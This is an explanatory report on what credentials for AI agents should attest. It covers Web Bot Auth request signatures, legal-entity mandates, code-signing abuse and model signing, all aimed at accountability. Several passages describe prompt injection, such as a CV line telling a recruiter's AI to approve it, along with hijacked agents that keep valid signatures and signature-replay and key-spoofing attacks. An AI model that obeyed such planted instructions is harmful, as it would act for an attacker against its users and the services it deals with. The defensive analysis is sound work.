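# What an AI Agent's Credential Should Attest, and Whom It Makes Accountable

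## What is an AI agent's credential, and whom could it name?

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to take actions with little step-by-step direction. Agents book travel, buy goods, post on forums and file forms for people who may not be watching. An agent's credential is a signed statement about it that others can check. The relying service is the website, company or other agent that receives the credential and decides how to respond.

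Websites and software have carried credentials of this general kind for decades. The form for agents is still undecided, and NIST, the US standards agency, is collecting comments on it through a project on software and AI agent identity and authorization at its cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE. Proposals differ most on what the credential should state. It could make claims about the company that runs the agent, the version of the model inside it, the person who gave the instructions, or the agent's behaviour in tests. Each claim is called an attestation, and the issuer is whoever signs the credential and so vouches for its claims.

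Whom the credential names matters because an agent cannot be accountable, in the sense of having to explain, remedy or pay. AI agents are not legal entities, as *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) notes, so anyone with a grievance has to find a person or a company. The paper compares this to tracing a car's driver through its licence plate and a registry.

Most agents today carry nothing so useful. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites a survey by the software company Gravitee in which only 21.9% of organisations treated agents as separate identities. Another 45.6% ran them on shared API keys, strings of characters that unlock a service for whoever presents them, so the service cannot use the key to tell one agent from another. The rest lent agents credentials made for human staff.

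### The parties behind one action

Suppose someone asks a travel company's assistant to book a hotel room. That person is the user. The travel company, which runs the agent and normally holds its signing key, is the operator (often called the "deployer"). A different company, the developer, trained the model. The agent may start other agents, called sub-agents, to do parts of the job, such as comparing prices or filling in the booking form. The hotel's website is the relying service.

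Suppose the hotel receives forty bookings instead of one. The user may have typed 40. The operator may have told the agent to retry whenever a page loads slowly, or the developer may have released a new version of the model that handles forms worse than the last. A sub-agent may have misread its part of the job. The hotel's own website may have failed to send a confirmation. A credential that names only one of these parties will help the hotel in some of these cases and send it to the wrong party in others.

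The roles can also overlap or be divided among several parties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run systems on models they trained, and a person who runs an agent on a home computer is both user and operator. An operator may also run a system for another company, which modifies it and offers it to the public. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) mentions such chains but leaves most of the difficulty for later work.

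*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) divides the work of identifying an agent among four kinds of company. Model developers supply verifiable information about the model's origin and flag material changes to the model. Agent developers, who write the software around the model, build the systems that issue credentials. Deployers manage each credential over its life, and cloud platforms tie it to the environment in which the agent runs, so that a thief cannot use it elsewhere. No one of these companies seems likely to hold all the facts a full credential would contain.

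When a thousand customers use the travel company's assistant in the hotel example at once, the company runs a thousand copies of it, all on the same model and with the same standing instructions. Each running copy, with its own user and interaction history, is an instance, which Chan, Kolt and colleagues equate roughly with one chat session. Instances of one model can behave quite differently because their users ask for different things, an attacker has taken control of one of them, or one malfunctions. A hotel that cannot tell instances apart cannot block only the one at fault. If it blocks the whole model because of forty bookings, it turns away every other customer who relies on that model.

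Instances are hard to count, though. If a user asks a chatbot to regenerate an answer and then continues from both versions, Chan, Kolt and colleagues treat the two conversations as separate instances, even though they share a history up to that point. A user can also connect two instances at home to form a third system, and the operator may never learn that it exists.

### Signatures, certificates and permission

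A credential is worth checking only if a stranger could not have forged it. Public-key signatures provide that assurance. Under NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), each signer has two mathematically related keys, a private key that the signer keeps secret and a public key that anyone may have. To sign a message, the signer's software usually first runs it through a hash function, which condenses text of any length into a short string called a digest. The software then computes the signature from the digest and the private key. The recipient computes the digest again from the message and uses the public key to check whether the signature is valid for that digest. The check fails if the message has changed at all or if the signature was made with a different private key.

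A successful test shows that a holder of the private key signed the message, but not who that holder is. In NIST's example, anyone with a working pair of keys can sign a message and claim to be the President of the United States. Certificates solve this problem by linking a public key to its owner's identity. A certification authority, which the recipient already trusts, sees proof of that identity and then signs a certificate containing both. The recipient checks the authority's signature, then uses the public key in the certificate to check the message. Browsers do this whenever they open a secure website.

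An authority may check identities carelessly, and a thief who copies a private key can sign as its owner until somebody notices. Revocation exists for such cases. It means declaring a credential invalid before it expires, so that relying services stop accepting it.

It also matters whose machine signs an agent's requests. The operator's software normally signs them, rather than the language model itself, so a signed web request is first of all evidence about the operator.

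Signatures and certificates are used for authentication, which means establishing who sent a request. Authorisation means establishing whether the sender is allowed to do what it requests. The hotel can be certain that the travel company's agent sent the request without knowing whether the user agreed to pay for forty rooms. One way to show the user's permission is a delegation token, a credential stating that a named user allowed a named agent to do certain things for a limited time.

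The distinction matters more for agents because outsiders can redirect them through prompt injection. An attacker plants instructions in material the agent will read, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them as if they came from its user or operator. This works because a language model receives instructions and data as one run of text, with no enforced boundary between them.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre describes a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's AI to approve it for interview. David C thinks developers may never fully remove this weakness, and advises them to use other safeguards to limit what the system around the model can do.

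An agent under an attacker's control keeps its credentials. Otsuka and colleagues describe how the token can carry a correct signature, the model can match its record, and every cryptographic check can succeed while the agent carries out someone else's instructions. The authentication has worked, since the request did come from the agent named in the credential. Narrow authorisation limits the damage. If the hotel enforces a permission for one room under £150, an attacker cannot make the agent book forty rooms, but can still make it book the wrong one.

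### The ID as a container

Chan, Kolt and colleagues developed the proposal to give each instance its own ID. They start by comparing it to an aircraft's tail number, which identifies a particular Boeing 747 and lets people look up its maintenance and incident history. Among existing digital identifiers, an API token usually identifies a user or device to a single service, and a user account only separates one customer's activity from another's. Neither would connect what an instance did at a hotel with what it later did at an airline.

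Chan, Kolt and colleagues define an ID as a container for an identifier and attributes. The identifier is a unique string that refers to one instance. It could have two parts, one shared by all instances of a system and one unique to the instance. An attribute is any information that could relate to the instance, such as earlier incidents, test results, the operator's standing instructions or the instance that created it. For a first version, they suggest that operators include the system card (a published description of the system and its tests), a database of incidents involving the system, and the IDs of any instances that this one descends from or has created.

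That list does not include the user's name. They think a user identifier is perhaps appropriate only when the stakes are high, such as when a company's agent works with critical infrastructure, and suggest that only government authorities may need to see some of this information.

For a relying service to trust that an ID describes the instance in front of it, four conditions are necessary:

1. The ID that arrives is the one that its author created.
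2. The author named on the ID did create it.
3. The ID belongs to the instance in question.
4. The relying service trusts the author.

Three attacks follow from these conditions. In tampering, someone alters the ID on its way to the relying service. The encryption that already protects most web traffic prevents this. In ID spoofing, an attacker writes a false ID and attributes it to a respectable author. A digital signature exposes the forgery. In instance spoofing, an attacker copies a genuine ID and attaches it to a different agent, much as a car thief might fit a real licence plate to a stolen car. This is harder to stop because the copied ID still carries a valid signature.

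The remedy is to bind the ID to the instance's particular outputs. Chan, Kolt and colleagues suggest C2PA, a standard for attaching signed records of origin to images and other content, as a model. If the binding fails, suspicion falls on the innocent user whose ID the attacker copied, so the researchers advise that IDs should probably never be the only evidence in an investigation.

A signature cannot make a relying service trust an ID's author or guarantee that the ID's contents are true. Chan, Kolt and colleagues leave the social question of trust aside, but they distinguish verifiability from accuracy. An ID may satisfy all four conditions for verifiability and still be wrong, because an honest author can sign a mistake. For example, by April 2024 OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the system card from the original release. An ID that linked to that card could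 have passed every check while describing an older model.

They recommend only limited trials, chiefly where agents move money or contact people, and suggest that services might slow down agents without IDs but should not shut them out. They are this cautious partly because they had not worked out a method for people who run their own agents and have no operator to issue the ID.

### Four levels and four attestations

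A credential format can hold almost any information, so it does not determine what the credential should identify. In their later paper, Chan, Wei and colleagues separate identity binding, which links an agent to a legal person or company, from certification of the agent's properties and behaviour. Otsuka and colleagues distinguish four levels of machine identity.

At the model level, identity consists of the trained model's architecture, training history and weights, which are the numbers set during training. Two companies' agents that run on the same weights have the same model-level identity, however differently they behave. At the agent level, identity is the configuration, meaning the standing instructions, tools and credentials that an operator has given the model and can change at any time. Otsuka and colleagues place most identity-related vulnerabilities at this level, since an attacker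 can inject instructions or steal a credential without altering the model.

A workload is one running process on one machine. Engineers already issue short-lived certificates to workloads at scale, but in the paper's words, such a certificate "authenticates the container and not the content". A workload is not quite the same as an instance, because one piece of hardware can serve several users' instances at once. Delegated authority is what a person or organisation has allowed the agent to do on their behalf. Any model, configured agent or workload can carry it.

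The four attestations under comparison do not line up neatly with these levels.

| Attestation | Nearest level | Party it leads to | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator: "this company runs this agent" | Running workload | Operator | Which model is inside, and who gave the instructions |
| Model version: "this model is running" | Model | Developer | Who runs it, and for whom |
| User: "this person allowed this" | Delegated authority | User | Whether the agent kept to the instructions |
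| Behaviour: "this agent passed these tests" | None; depends on model and configuration together | Issuer of the test result | Whether this instance behaves as the tested one did |

The operator's row fits least well because a workload certificate identifies a process, a host and perhaps a cloud account. It leads to a company's legal name only if someone has tied the account to the company. Behaviour has no level of its own because it is something an agent does, and the same configuration can behave well one day and badly the next.

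Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, do include behaviour. Their four layers are a fingerprint of the model, a fingerprint of its behaviour over time, a cryptographic key, and a delegation that ties the agent's actions to a human being. They argue that a bad actor could otherwise register a valid identifier, build up a good reputation and then quietly swap the model for a malicious one. They and Otsuka and colleagues agree that workload identity would not expose the swap, because it proves which container is running but not which weights are in it or how they behave.

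### Three jobs for a credential

Casper and colleagues list three functions for agent identifiers and credentials: letting a counterparty verify whom it is dealing with, attributing actions after the fact, and supporting intervention when a system malfunctions or causes harm. Verification happens before the hotel accepts a booking. After something goes wrong, a credential may help establish which person or company is legally liable, and help trace the incident from the harmful act back through instances and operators to the people behind them. It may also make it possible to revoke the agent's access before it does more harm.

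A credential needs different contents for each of these jobs, as two hypothetical cases from Chan, Kolt and colleagues show. In one, an agent that gathers recommendations across many websites malfunctions and begins to spam forums and overload services. Each service can cancel its own API token, but the agent can move on to new services. If the agent presents the same ID everywhere, the complaints reach its operator under one identifier, and the operator can shut that instance down. This doesn't require the user's name, but it does require the operator to respond to complaints, and Chan, Kolt and colleagues concede that an operator might not.

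In the other case, a user tells an agent to run telephone scams, and it creates sub-agents, perhaps with several different operators, to place the calls. The telephone company stores each sub-agent's ID with the record of the call. Police follow the links from the sub-agent to the original agent and then to the user, possibly with a warrant for the operators' logs. This tracing requires links between instances, which a stop order does not. The IDs might only save time, since police could already ask internet providers to trace the network addresses. A careful scammer would pick operators that issue no IDs, unless the telephone company refused to connect agents without one.

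Establishing liability takes still more information. The claimant needs to identify a person or company that a court can reach, and needs evidence about the particular instance, such as whether an outsider had hijacked it. An instance identifier alone does not identify that person or company. In a dispute over the forty rooms, the travel company's name would tell the hotel whom to contact, but a record that the user had approved one room could matter more in deciding who pays.

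## What does a signed web request prove about who runs an agent?

After forty unwanted bookings, the hotel would search its server logs for whoever sent them. Logs normally record the User-Agent header, a line of text in which the visiting software identifies itself, and the IP address, the network address from which the request came. Both are poor evidence about an agent. Any program can copy another's User-Agent text, and Cloudflare, which relays and filters traffic for many websites, notes that agents often use the Chrome browser's. Companies that rent machines from the same cloud provider can share an IP address, and the addresses change.

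Web Bot Auth, which Cloudflare proposed in May 2025, adds a signature to each request. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the Internet's technical standards, adopted it as a draft on 1 September 2026. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out this version, revision 00, which could change before it expires on 5 March 2027. Meunier works for Cloudflare and Major for Google.

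### What the signature covers

A web request has a method, which is the action the sender wants, usually GET to read a page or POST to submit something. It also has a path that identifies the page, headers that carry labelled information, and sometimes a body, such as the contents of a form. Proxies, the servers that relay traffic between a sender and a website, often change some of these parts, for example by adding a header. Any such change would invalidate a signature over the whole request.

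HTTP Message Signatures, which the IETF published as RFC 9421 in February 2024, avoids the problem by letting the signer choose which parts of the request to sign, called the covered components. The signer's software writes each component and its value on a separate line, adds a last line listing the components and details such as the time, and signs the resulting text. The website rebuilds the text from the request and checks the signature against it. If anyone has changed a covered component, the texts differ and the check fails, but changes to other parts of the request don't affect the check.

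Web Bot Auth is a narrower set of rules built on RFC 9421. It sets the minimum that an agent's signature must cover and specifies where the website can find the key. In Meunier and Major's sample request, an agent asks for a page at origin.example.com and signs as signer.example.com. The request has three signature headers, and the one called Signature-Input contains the four values from `created` to `tag`.

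| Part of the request | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `GET /path/to/resource HTTP/1.1` | The agent asks to read one page. The signature covers neither the method nor the path. |
| `Host: origin.example.com` | The website that the agent is addressing. The signature covers this name, which RFC 9421 calls `@authority`. |
| `Signature: sig=abc==` | The signature itself, here a short placeholder. The label `sig` connects it to the other two headers. |
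| `Signature-Input: sig=("@authority" "signature-agent";key="sig")` | The list of covered components: the host name and the signer's entry in the Signature-Agent header. |
| `created=1700000000` | The time of signing in seconds since the start of 1970, which works out as 14 November 2023. |
| `expires=1700011111` | The time at which the signature lapses, about three hours later. The draft recommends no more than 24 hours. |
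| `keyid="ba3e64=="` | A placeholder for a digest of the public key. The website uses it to pick the right key. |
| `tag="web-bot-auth"` | The purpose of the signature, so that the website can ignore signatures made under other schemes. |
| `Signature-Agent: sig="…"` | The web address where the signer publishes its public keys, here at signer.example.com. The signature covers it, so nobody can substitute another address. |

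### Finding the key

The protocol does not require the hotel to have dealt with the travel company before. The hotel's server takes the address from the Signature-Agent header, adds a path the draft reserves for this purpose, and fetches a list of public keys over an encrypted connection. It checks the signature with the key whose digest matches `keyid` and keeps the list for later requests. The draft also allows addresses that point directly to a list of keys or to a document describing the software.

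The hotel identifies the sender by the address rather than by the key, so the travel company can change its keys regularly and the hotel will still recognize it. The company can also remove a stolen key from the list, but the draft doesn't define a way to revoke keys, and websites may accept the stolen key until their stored copies expire.

A website that looks up stored keys by `keyid` alone can attribute a request to the wrong company. Suppose a fraudster publishes a key at their own address and sends the hotel one properly signed request, so the hotel's server stores the key. The fraudster then signs another request with the same key but gives the travel company's address. The server finds the stored key, verifies the signature, and logs the request as the travel company's. The travel company can't notice, because the hotel's server never contacts it. Meunier and Major therefore require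 websites to look up each key by both its `keyid` and the address that supplied it.

The check can also be inconclusive, for instance because the signer's server is down. Meunier and Major advise websites to record such requests as "unverified", separately from those with a bad signature. Otherwise, a single outage could make all of one operator's agents look like forgeries at once.

### What the hotel can conclude

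A valid signature proves that someone holding a key published at the address signed the covered parts of the request. The encrypted connection shows that the named host supplied the list of keys, so whoever controls the address has vouched for the key. This is much better evidence than a User-Agent header. It is also stronger evidence in a dispute than a shared password, because the hotel does not have the private key and could not have made the signature itself. Meunier and Major ban signatures based on shared secrets partly for this reason.

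The draft also states that a valid signature does not show who operates the agent, whether it is benign, or whether the request is authorised, even though the draft's purpose is to let agents identify themselves. The more common reading is that of Tech Policy Press, an online magazine, which writes that "Web Bot Auth tells you which company operates a bot". A website will often guess the company correctly, since an agent that signs from a famous company's domain probably belongs to that company, but the website must already know whose domain it is.

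The address in a signed request may not show who operates the agent. Anyone can register a domain that resembles the travel company's and sign from it with valid keys. On a host that many customers share, an address with a longer path may belong to one of the customers, and only the reserved path commits the owner of the domain.

The signer may also be a company that only provides the infrastructure an agent runs on. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* defines a category of "signed agents" that end users generally direct, and whose requests the infrastructure or remote browsing platform signs. If the travel company rents a remote browser for its assistant, the signature identifies the browser company, and the hotel has to ask that company who its customer is.

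As a partial remedy, the draft lets several parties sign one request. In its example, a user's agent signs a request and passes it to a remote browser, which adds a signature that also covers the agent's. The website receives both addresses and can check both signatures. The signatures show that the browser forwarded a request bearing the agent's signature, but not that the agent had authorised the browser to act for it.

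Meunier and Major leave delegation to other specifications. They also advise against tying a key to an individual, since websites could use it to track that person. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that the IETF held an exploratory session on delegation and traceability at its San Francisco meeting, where identifying agents was a recurring theme.

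### Replaying a signature

The signature in the sample covers the host name and the address of the keys, but not what the agent asked for. Suppose the travel company's agent sends the hotel such a request to read the list of rooms. Someone who sees the request copies its three signature headers onto a POST request to the booking page, with a body that orders forty rooms. The hotel's server rebuilds the signed text from the host name, the key address and the details in Signature-Input. None of these has changed, so the signature is valid until it expires. The copy works only at this hotel's website, because the signature covers the host name.

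Encryption hides the request from most outsiders while it travels, so the most likely thief is someone with access to a place where the encryption ends, such as a proxy in front of the hotel's server, or to the logs kept there.

A signer can prevent this kind of reuse by covering more of the request. Adding `@method` stops anyone from turning a request to read into a request to submit. Adding `@path` limits the signature to one page, and adding `@target-uri` limits it to the full address, including any search terms at the end. However, a proxy that reorders those terms will invalidate a signature that covers `@target-uri`. To cover the body as well, the agent must send a Content-Digest header, which holds a digest of the body, and include that header in the signature.

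Meunier and Major recommend the narrower signatures but do not require them. They leave the digest optional because most automated traffic only reads pages, and because computing a digest would force agents to hold back data they could otherwise send as they go. That is reasonable for a program that indexes websites but less so for an agent that spends money, because the number of rooms is likely to be in the body of the request. Without a digest, the signature shows only that a holder of the travel company's key signed some request to the hotel's website at a certain time. Neither the hotel nor the travel company can use it to prove whether the agent ordered one room or forty.

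Even a signature that covers every part of a request is also valid on an exact copy. If someone resends a signed booking for one room forty times before the signature expires, all forty pass the check. RFC 9421 allows for a nonce, a value that the signer uses only once and the website remembers, to prevent this, but Web Bot Auth does not require one. Rijo (2026) reports in *Explaining Web Bot Auth* that Cloudflare does not check for repeated nonces and instead suggests that signatures expire after about a minute, which is still enough time for a program to send forty bookings. The hotel would do better to issue a reference number for each booking and accept it only once.

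### From a web address to a company

To claim money from the travel company, the hotel needs to know which legal entity is behind the address. The Legal Entity Identifier (LEI), a 20-character code that banks and regulators already use to identify organisations, could provide this. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF) manages the system, overseen by a committee of public authorities from more than 50 jurisdictions.

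LEIs are public, so a fraudster can copy a real company's LEI on to any website. GLEIF therefore promotes the verifiable LEI (vLEI), a set of signed credentials that lets a company prove that it, or someone acting for it, made a statement. The vLEI now has an international standard, ISO 17442-3, according to GLEIF's *The missing trust layer in digital assets* (2026).

GLEIF's *Agentic AI in Payments* (2026), a working paper written with several technology companies, proposes to extend these credentials to agents. The chain would run as follows:

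1. The LEI identifies the company, and a vLEI credential lets others verify that identity digitally.
2. A role credential identifies an officer of the company, such as its chief financial officer.
3. The officer issues an Agent Mandate Credential to the agent. It states what kinds of action the agent may take, up to what amount, with which counterparties and for how long.

In GLEIF's example, a chief financial officer authorises a treasury agent to exchange currencies up to a set limit. When the agent finds an opportunity, it sends a payment instruction and the whole chain to the company's payment provider. Before paying, the provider verifies the chain and checks that nobody has revoked the mandate and that the transaction is within the mandate's terms. The agent never has to present the company's account credentials. Each of its actions leaves a signed record that can be traced to a named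 officer of a named company.

This would give a claimant far more than a Web Bot Auth signature does, but the mandate credential is only a proposal. It still needs a defined data format and a standard way for payment providers to check it, and GLEIF has not settled whether an agent could pass part of its mandate to a sub-agent. The paper also leaves open how anyone would confirm that the running agent has the configuration the officer authorised. If a cloud company hosts the agent, it may also hold the agent's signing keys, and a thief or a court could then obtain them from the cloud company instead of the operator.

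Web Bot Auth does not define a link to the LEI, but one could be added. Meunier and Major expect websites to attach further information to a signer's domain name, and they let agents sign extra headers. The travel company could publish a statement, signed with its vLEI credentials, that the keys at its web address belong to it. The hotel would check this statement once and record the company's LEI next to the address. Whoever controls the address and whoever holds the LEI would both have to confirm the link, because otherwise a fraudster could claim to be a well-known company, or a company could claim someone else's address.

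With a verified LEI, the hotel would know whom to sue, but not whether it would win. Kech (2026) argues in *When AI agents transact, who stands behind them?* that the law already assigns responsibility, but that there is no fast way to prove which organisation stands behind an agent and who authorised it. Kech is GLEIF's chief executive, so the argument favours GLEIF's own system, but it describes the hotel's problem fairly well. The LEI is of little use against a private person who runs an agent at home.

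GLEIF's working paper is more cautious about identifying the agent itself. Agents consist of many pieces of software that keep changing, and the paper predicts that a universal identity standard for them will take a long time. It suggests that, until then, it may be enough to establish who controls an agent and what that party has allowed it to do.

### Who signs and who checks

Companies started using Web Bot Auth well before the working group had adopted any document. Cloudflare began accepting signatures for its list of verified bots in July 2025. Rijo, who runs the trade publication PPC Land, found that several large companies were signing requests by September 2026. *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026) reports that DataDome, a bot-detection company, noticed signatures on some of Meta's traffic as well in October.

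| Agent or service | What carries a signature | Where the signature leads |
|---|---|---|
| Google-Agent | A subset of requests, as an experiment | Google |
| ChatGPT agent | Outbound requests | OpenAI |
| Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, on which other companies run agents | Browser traffic, under a key for the whole service | Amazon, not the company running the agent |
| Meta's Muse and Meta-WebIndexer | A few requests, since about 12 October 2026 | Meta |

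Google advises websites to keep relying mainly on IP addresses and domain records, and to treat its signatures as a supplement. The payment networks Visa and Mastercard have gone further and built their schemes for shopping agents on the same kind of signature. Both schemes have handled live transactions since December 2025, according to GLEIF's working paper.

In most deployments, a proxy company checks signatures for the websites behind it. Meunier and Major designed the protocol so that a signer and a website would need no earlier relationship, but Cloudflare, which checks signatures across its network, requires operators to register their list of keys before it counts their traffic as verified. An operator that wants recognition from Cloudflare's customers therefore has to apply to Cloudflare first, although a companion draft describes a common format for registries of signers. Browserbase,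 which rents out cloud browsers for agents, compares a signature to a passport and concedes that its usefulness depends on how many parties accept it.

Whether a site recognizes an agent can decide whether the agent gets in. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026) found that between a fifth and a quarter of sites refused an agent that declared itself but could not prove its name, while Anthropic's verified fetcher got in. A few intermediaries set most of this policy. Since websites can also verify a fetcher by its IP address, the result shows the value of recognition in general rather than of signatures in particular. It also suggests that an operator that cannot prove its agent's name may do better by passing the agent off as an ordinary browser than by naming it honestly.

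Shared signatures cause a different problem. If a hotel receives abusive requests under AgentCore's key, it cannot tell from the signature which of Amazon's customers to block. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a website can see the intermediary but not the user behind it. One answer is a Hashed User ID, which now lets websites act against a single account behind a shared agent, according to Rijo's *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (2026). A new coalition, whose members remain unnamed, is taking the subject of agent identity to the IETF.

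### Known senders, unknown intentions

Reyzelman (2026), in *Intent, Not Identity*, objects that the identity layer now being built will tell websites who is visiting, but not whether to let them in. Cloudflare has made a similar point about distinguishing bots from people: "There are wanted bots and there are unwanted humans." In its view, website owners need to know what a visitor intends and how it behaves.

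Meunier and Major leave it to each website to judge whether an agent is benign. Their proposal lets a website tell when it is dealing with the same party as before. If a travel company's agents have made a thousand proper bookings at a hotel, the hotel has some reason to accept the next one. Such a record takes time to build, and it doesn't help the hotel judge a sender it has never dealt with.

Past conduct is also a poor guide once an attacker has hijacked the agent through prompt injection, since its requests still carry the travel company's valid signature. After an incident, though, the hotel can use that signature to identify the travel company or its browser supplier, which can search its logs for the planted instructions. Reyzelman's objection is therefore a good argument against admitting an agent because of its signature alone, but a much weaker one against using signatures to trace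 an incident.

Agents that do not declare themselves are harder to deal with. Loosemore (2026), in *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for leaders of public services and established businesses, notes that only some agents sign their traffic from cloud browsers. Others work inside the user's own browser or phone app, so the website may receive the same cookies, account details and device signals as it would from the person. Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity concerns one such agent, which shops from inside a customer's browser. There may soon be very many of them. Le Hegaret (2026), in *W3C and the State of the Web in the AI Era*, writes that every major AI platform now includes a browser that an agent can drive. W3C is the consortium that develops web standards.

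The draft "targets honest clients that want to be recognised across requests". Meunier and Major accept that an agent can abandon one address and set up another. They add that a website can learn nothing from a missing signature, because the sender may be a person, an agent, or an agent trying to hide, and most web requests are unsigned.

Even with this reply, the objection holds for anyone who means harm, since a fraudster can leave the signature out. Signatures are still useful because honest operators also cause accidents. A company whose agent retries a booking forty times because a page loaded slowly has no reason to hide, and may want the hotel to reach it quickly. A signature helps most in incidents like this, but the operator would probably have cooperated without one, so the hotel mainly gains time and certainty about whom to call.

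A website could try refusing unsigned agents. Loosemore's diagram has the rule "No signature, no entry" for agents that ask a service to act. The rule can work at an interface built for software, but on an ordinary website it would turn away human customers, whose browsers do not sign requests either. Loosemore accepts that a service often cannot tell an agent from the customer it acts for.

For that reason Loosemore also wants safeguards on the action itself, such as a spending cap, a fresh confirmation from the customer, a receipt and a way to undo the transaction. If the hotel asked customers to confirm any order for more than three rooms, it could stop the forty bookings regardless of who sent them, as long as the agent could not confirm the order itself. If the bookings went through anyway, the hotel's only evidence of who made them would be the customer's login. Loosemore advises services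 to treat a login as evidence of who controls the account, not as proof that a person pressed the button. An undeclared agent can therefore be traced to its user, who may have done nothing wrong, but not to the company whose software made the mistake.

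## Can a credential prove which software and which model are running?

A signed request could show the hotel that the forty bookings came from the travel company, but not whether the fault lay in the company's booking software or in the model inside it. The company might not know either. To find out, someone has to establish what was running at the time. Software publishers solved part of this problem long ago with code signing, which lets a computer check a program before running it.

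### Signing a program

*Certified Malware* (Kim, Kwon and Dumitras, 2017) describes how code signing works on Windows. The publisher signs a digest of the finished program and distributes the program with the signature and a certificate, in which a certificate authority vouches for the publisher's name. Windows checks the signature and certificate when a user installs the program, and displays the publisher's name if the program asks for administrator rights.

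Publishers can also send the digest to a time-stamping authority, which signs it together with the current time. This proves that the publisher signed the program while the certificate was valid, so the signature remains valid after the certificate expires.

A valid signature shows who published a program file and that the file has not been altered since it was signed, but not that the program is well made or that the publisher is honest. It also covers only the file before launch. An agent receives most of its instructions after launch, so a prompt injection can change what the agent does without invalidating the signature.

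### Malware with valid signatures

Criminals want signatures too, because Windows and antivirus programs trust signed files more. Kim and colleagues made the first systematic study of signed malware. They started with about 70 million files that Symantec's antivirus software had flagged on customers' computers, and found signer information for 1,053,114 of them. After removing adware and files with incomplete records, they had 153,853 signed files. They counted a file as malware only if at least 20 antivirus engines flagged it, which left 325. Of these, 189 had a proper signature. Most of the other 136 had one that did not match the file, usually because someone had copied it from another program.

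They then looked at how the malware authors had obtained their certificates. In 72 cases, someone had probably stolen a legitimate publisher's key or used its signing machine. In 27 cases, a certificate authority had issued the certificate to someone impersonating a real company. Eight publishers confirmed that their keys had been stolen, and five of them had not known about it.

These figures are old, and because the test was strict, 325 is a poor guide to how common signed malware was. *Understanding the Status and Strategies of the Code Signing Abuse Ecosystem* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied a much larger collection, most of it signed after 2017. Of 1.33 million signed malware files, about 228,000 were signed with a certificate from a public authority. When the paper was written, 91,346 of those still passed Windows's own check, and authorities had revoked fewer than a fifth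 of the certificates involved.

Zhao and colleagues also found applicants who obtained several certificates by varying their names slightly. One replaced the capital I in "SOLUTIONS" with a lower-case L, and others used invisible characters. An authority that had refused one spelling might accept another. A hotel that blocks an operator by name could also miss a variant spelling, which is a good reason to record a code such as the LEI as well.

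### A signing service for criminals

Buying a certificate eventually became easier than stealing one. *Issued for Abuse* (Kozák, Kwon and colleagues, 2018) found that underground vendors had become malware authors' leading source of certificates by 2017. Microsoft's *Exposing Fox Tempest* (2026) describes a later service that signed malware for customers, who never handled a certificate themselves. From at least May 2025, criminals could upload malware to a website run by a group Microsoft calls Fox Tempest, pay thousands of dollars, and get the file back with a valid signature.

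The certificates came from Microsoft's signing service, which checks the identity of each applicant. Microsoft thinks the group very likely used stolen identities from the United States and Canada. The group created more than a thousand certificates, each valid for only 72 hours. One customer, a ransomware group, had a fake Microsoft Teams installer signed and bought advertisements that led people to it. The installer gave the customer remote access to victims' computers, and in some cases the customer then deployed ransomware.

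In May 2026 Microsoft went to court, seized the website and took hundreds of Fox Tempest's virtual machines offline. The group responded by trying to move its customers to another company's signing service, according to Microsoft's *Disrupting Fox Tempest* (2026).

Zhao and colleagues, whose malware samples end in 2024, had found an unusually low rate of abuse among Microsoft's certificates. Evidently, an issuer with a good record can still be deceived a thousand times. The more awkward problem for accountability is that an investigator who follows the name on a certificate obtained by deception may find a victim of identity theft.

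The CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary group of certificate issuers and software makers, sets the rules for publicly trusted code-signing certificates. Since 1 June 2023, it has required publishers to generate, store and use their private keys inside a hardware module, a device that signs on request without releasing the key. Its *Ballot CSC-31* (2025) cut the maximum lifetime of a certificate from 39 months to 460 days, starting on 1 March 2026.

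The hardware rule makes it much harder to copy a key, though an intruder who controls the publisher's computer may still be able to use the module to sign files. The shorter lifetime limits how long an abuser can keep signing new files, but it does little about files that already carry a timestamp. Neither rule would have stopped Fox Tempest, which applied for its own certificates and used each for at most three days.

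### Public logs of what was signed

Kim and colleagues point out that no official list of code-signing certificates existed, so a company could not look up whether someone had obtained one in its name. A transparency log fills this gap. An issuer or publisher adds each certificate or signature to this public record, and nobody can remove an entry without leaving evidence. Browsers already rely on such logs for website certificates.

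Sigstore, an open-source project, keeps a log of signed software. A developer signs in with an existing account, such as email, and receives a certificate that lasts about ten minutes. The developer's signing tool signs a file with a new key, then discards the key so that it can't be stolen later. The log records the file's digest, the signature and the certificate. Anyone who downloads the file can check the signature and confirm that it is in the log.

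The log's software hashes every entry, then repeatedly hashes the digests in pairs until one digest, the root, remains. The log's operator signs the root. If anyone changes an old entry, the root changes too. The operator can prove that an entry is present by supplying only the digests needed to recompute the root from it, about 20 in a log with a million entries. Outside monitors can compare successive roots to confirm that the operator has only added entries.

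Zhao and colleagues recommend that certificate authorities keep logs of this kind to support audits and help legitimate certificate holders discover abuse. But the logs are useful only if someone checks them. Kim and colleagues observe that companies outside the software industry are easy targets for impersonation because they don't expect it. Such companies are also unlikely to search a log for their own names.

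For an agent, a log would be useful mainly after an incident. If the travel company logged the digest of every release of its assistant, an investigator could see which release was current on the day of the forty bookings, and the company could not later claim it was a different one. But the log would not show that the assistant was actually running that release.

### From programs to models

A model's weights are also stored in files, so a developer can sign them in the same way. Large models usually come as several files, so the developer can list the digest of each in a document called a manifest and sign that. Someone who downloads the model can then confirm that every file is the one the developer released. A model card, by contrast, describes a model but gives no cryptographic guarantee that a deployed model matches the description, as Otsuka and colleagues note.

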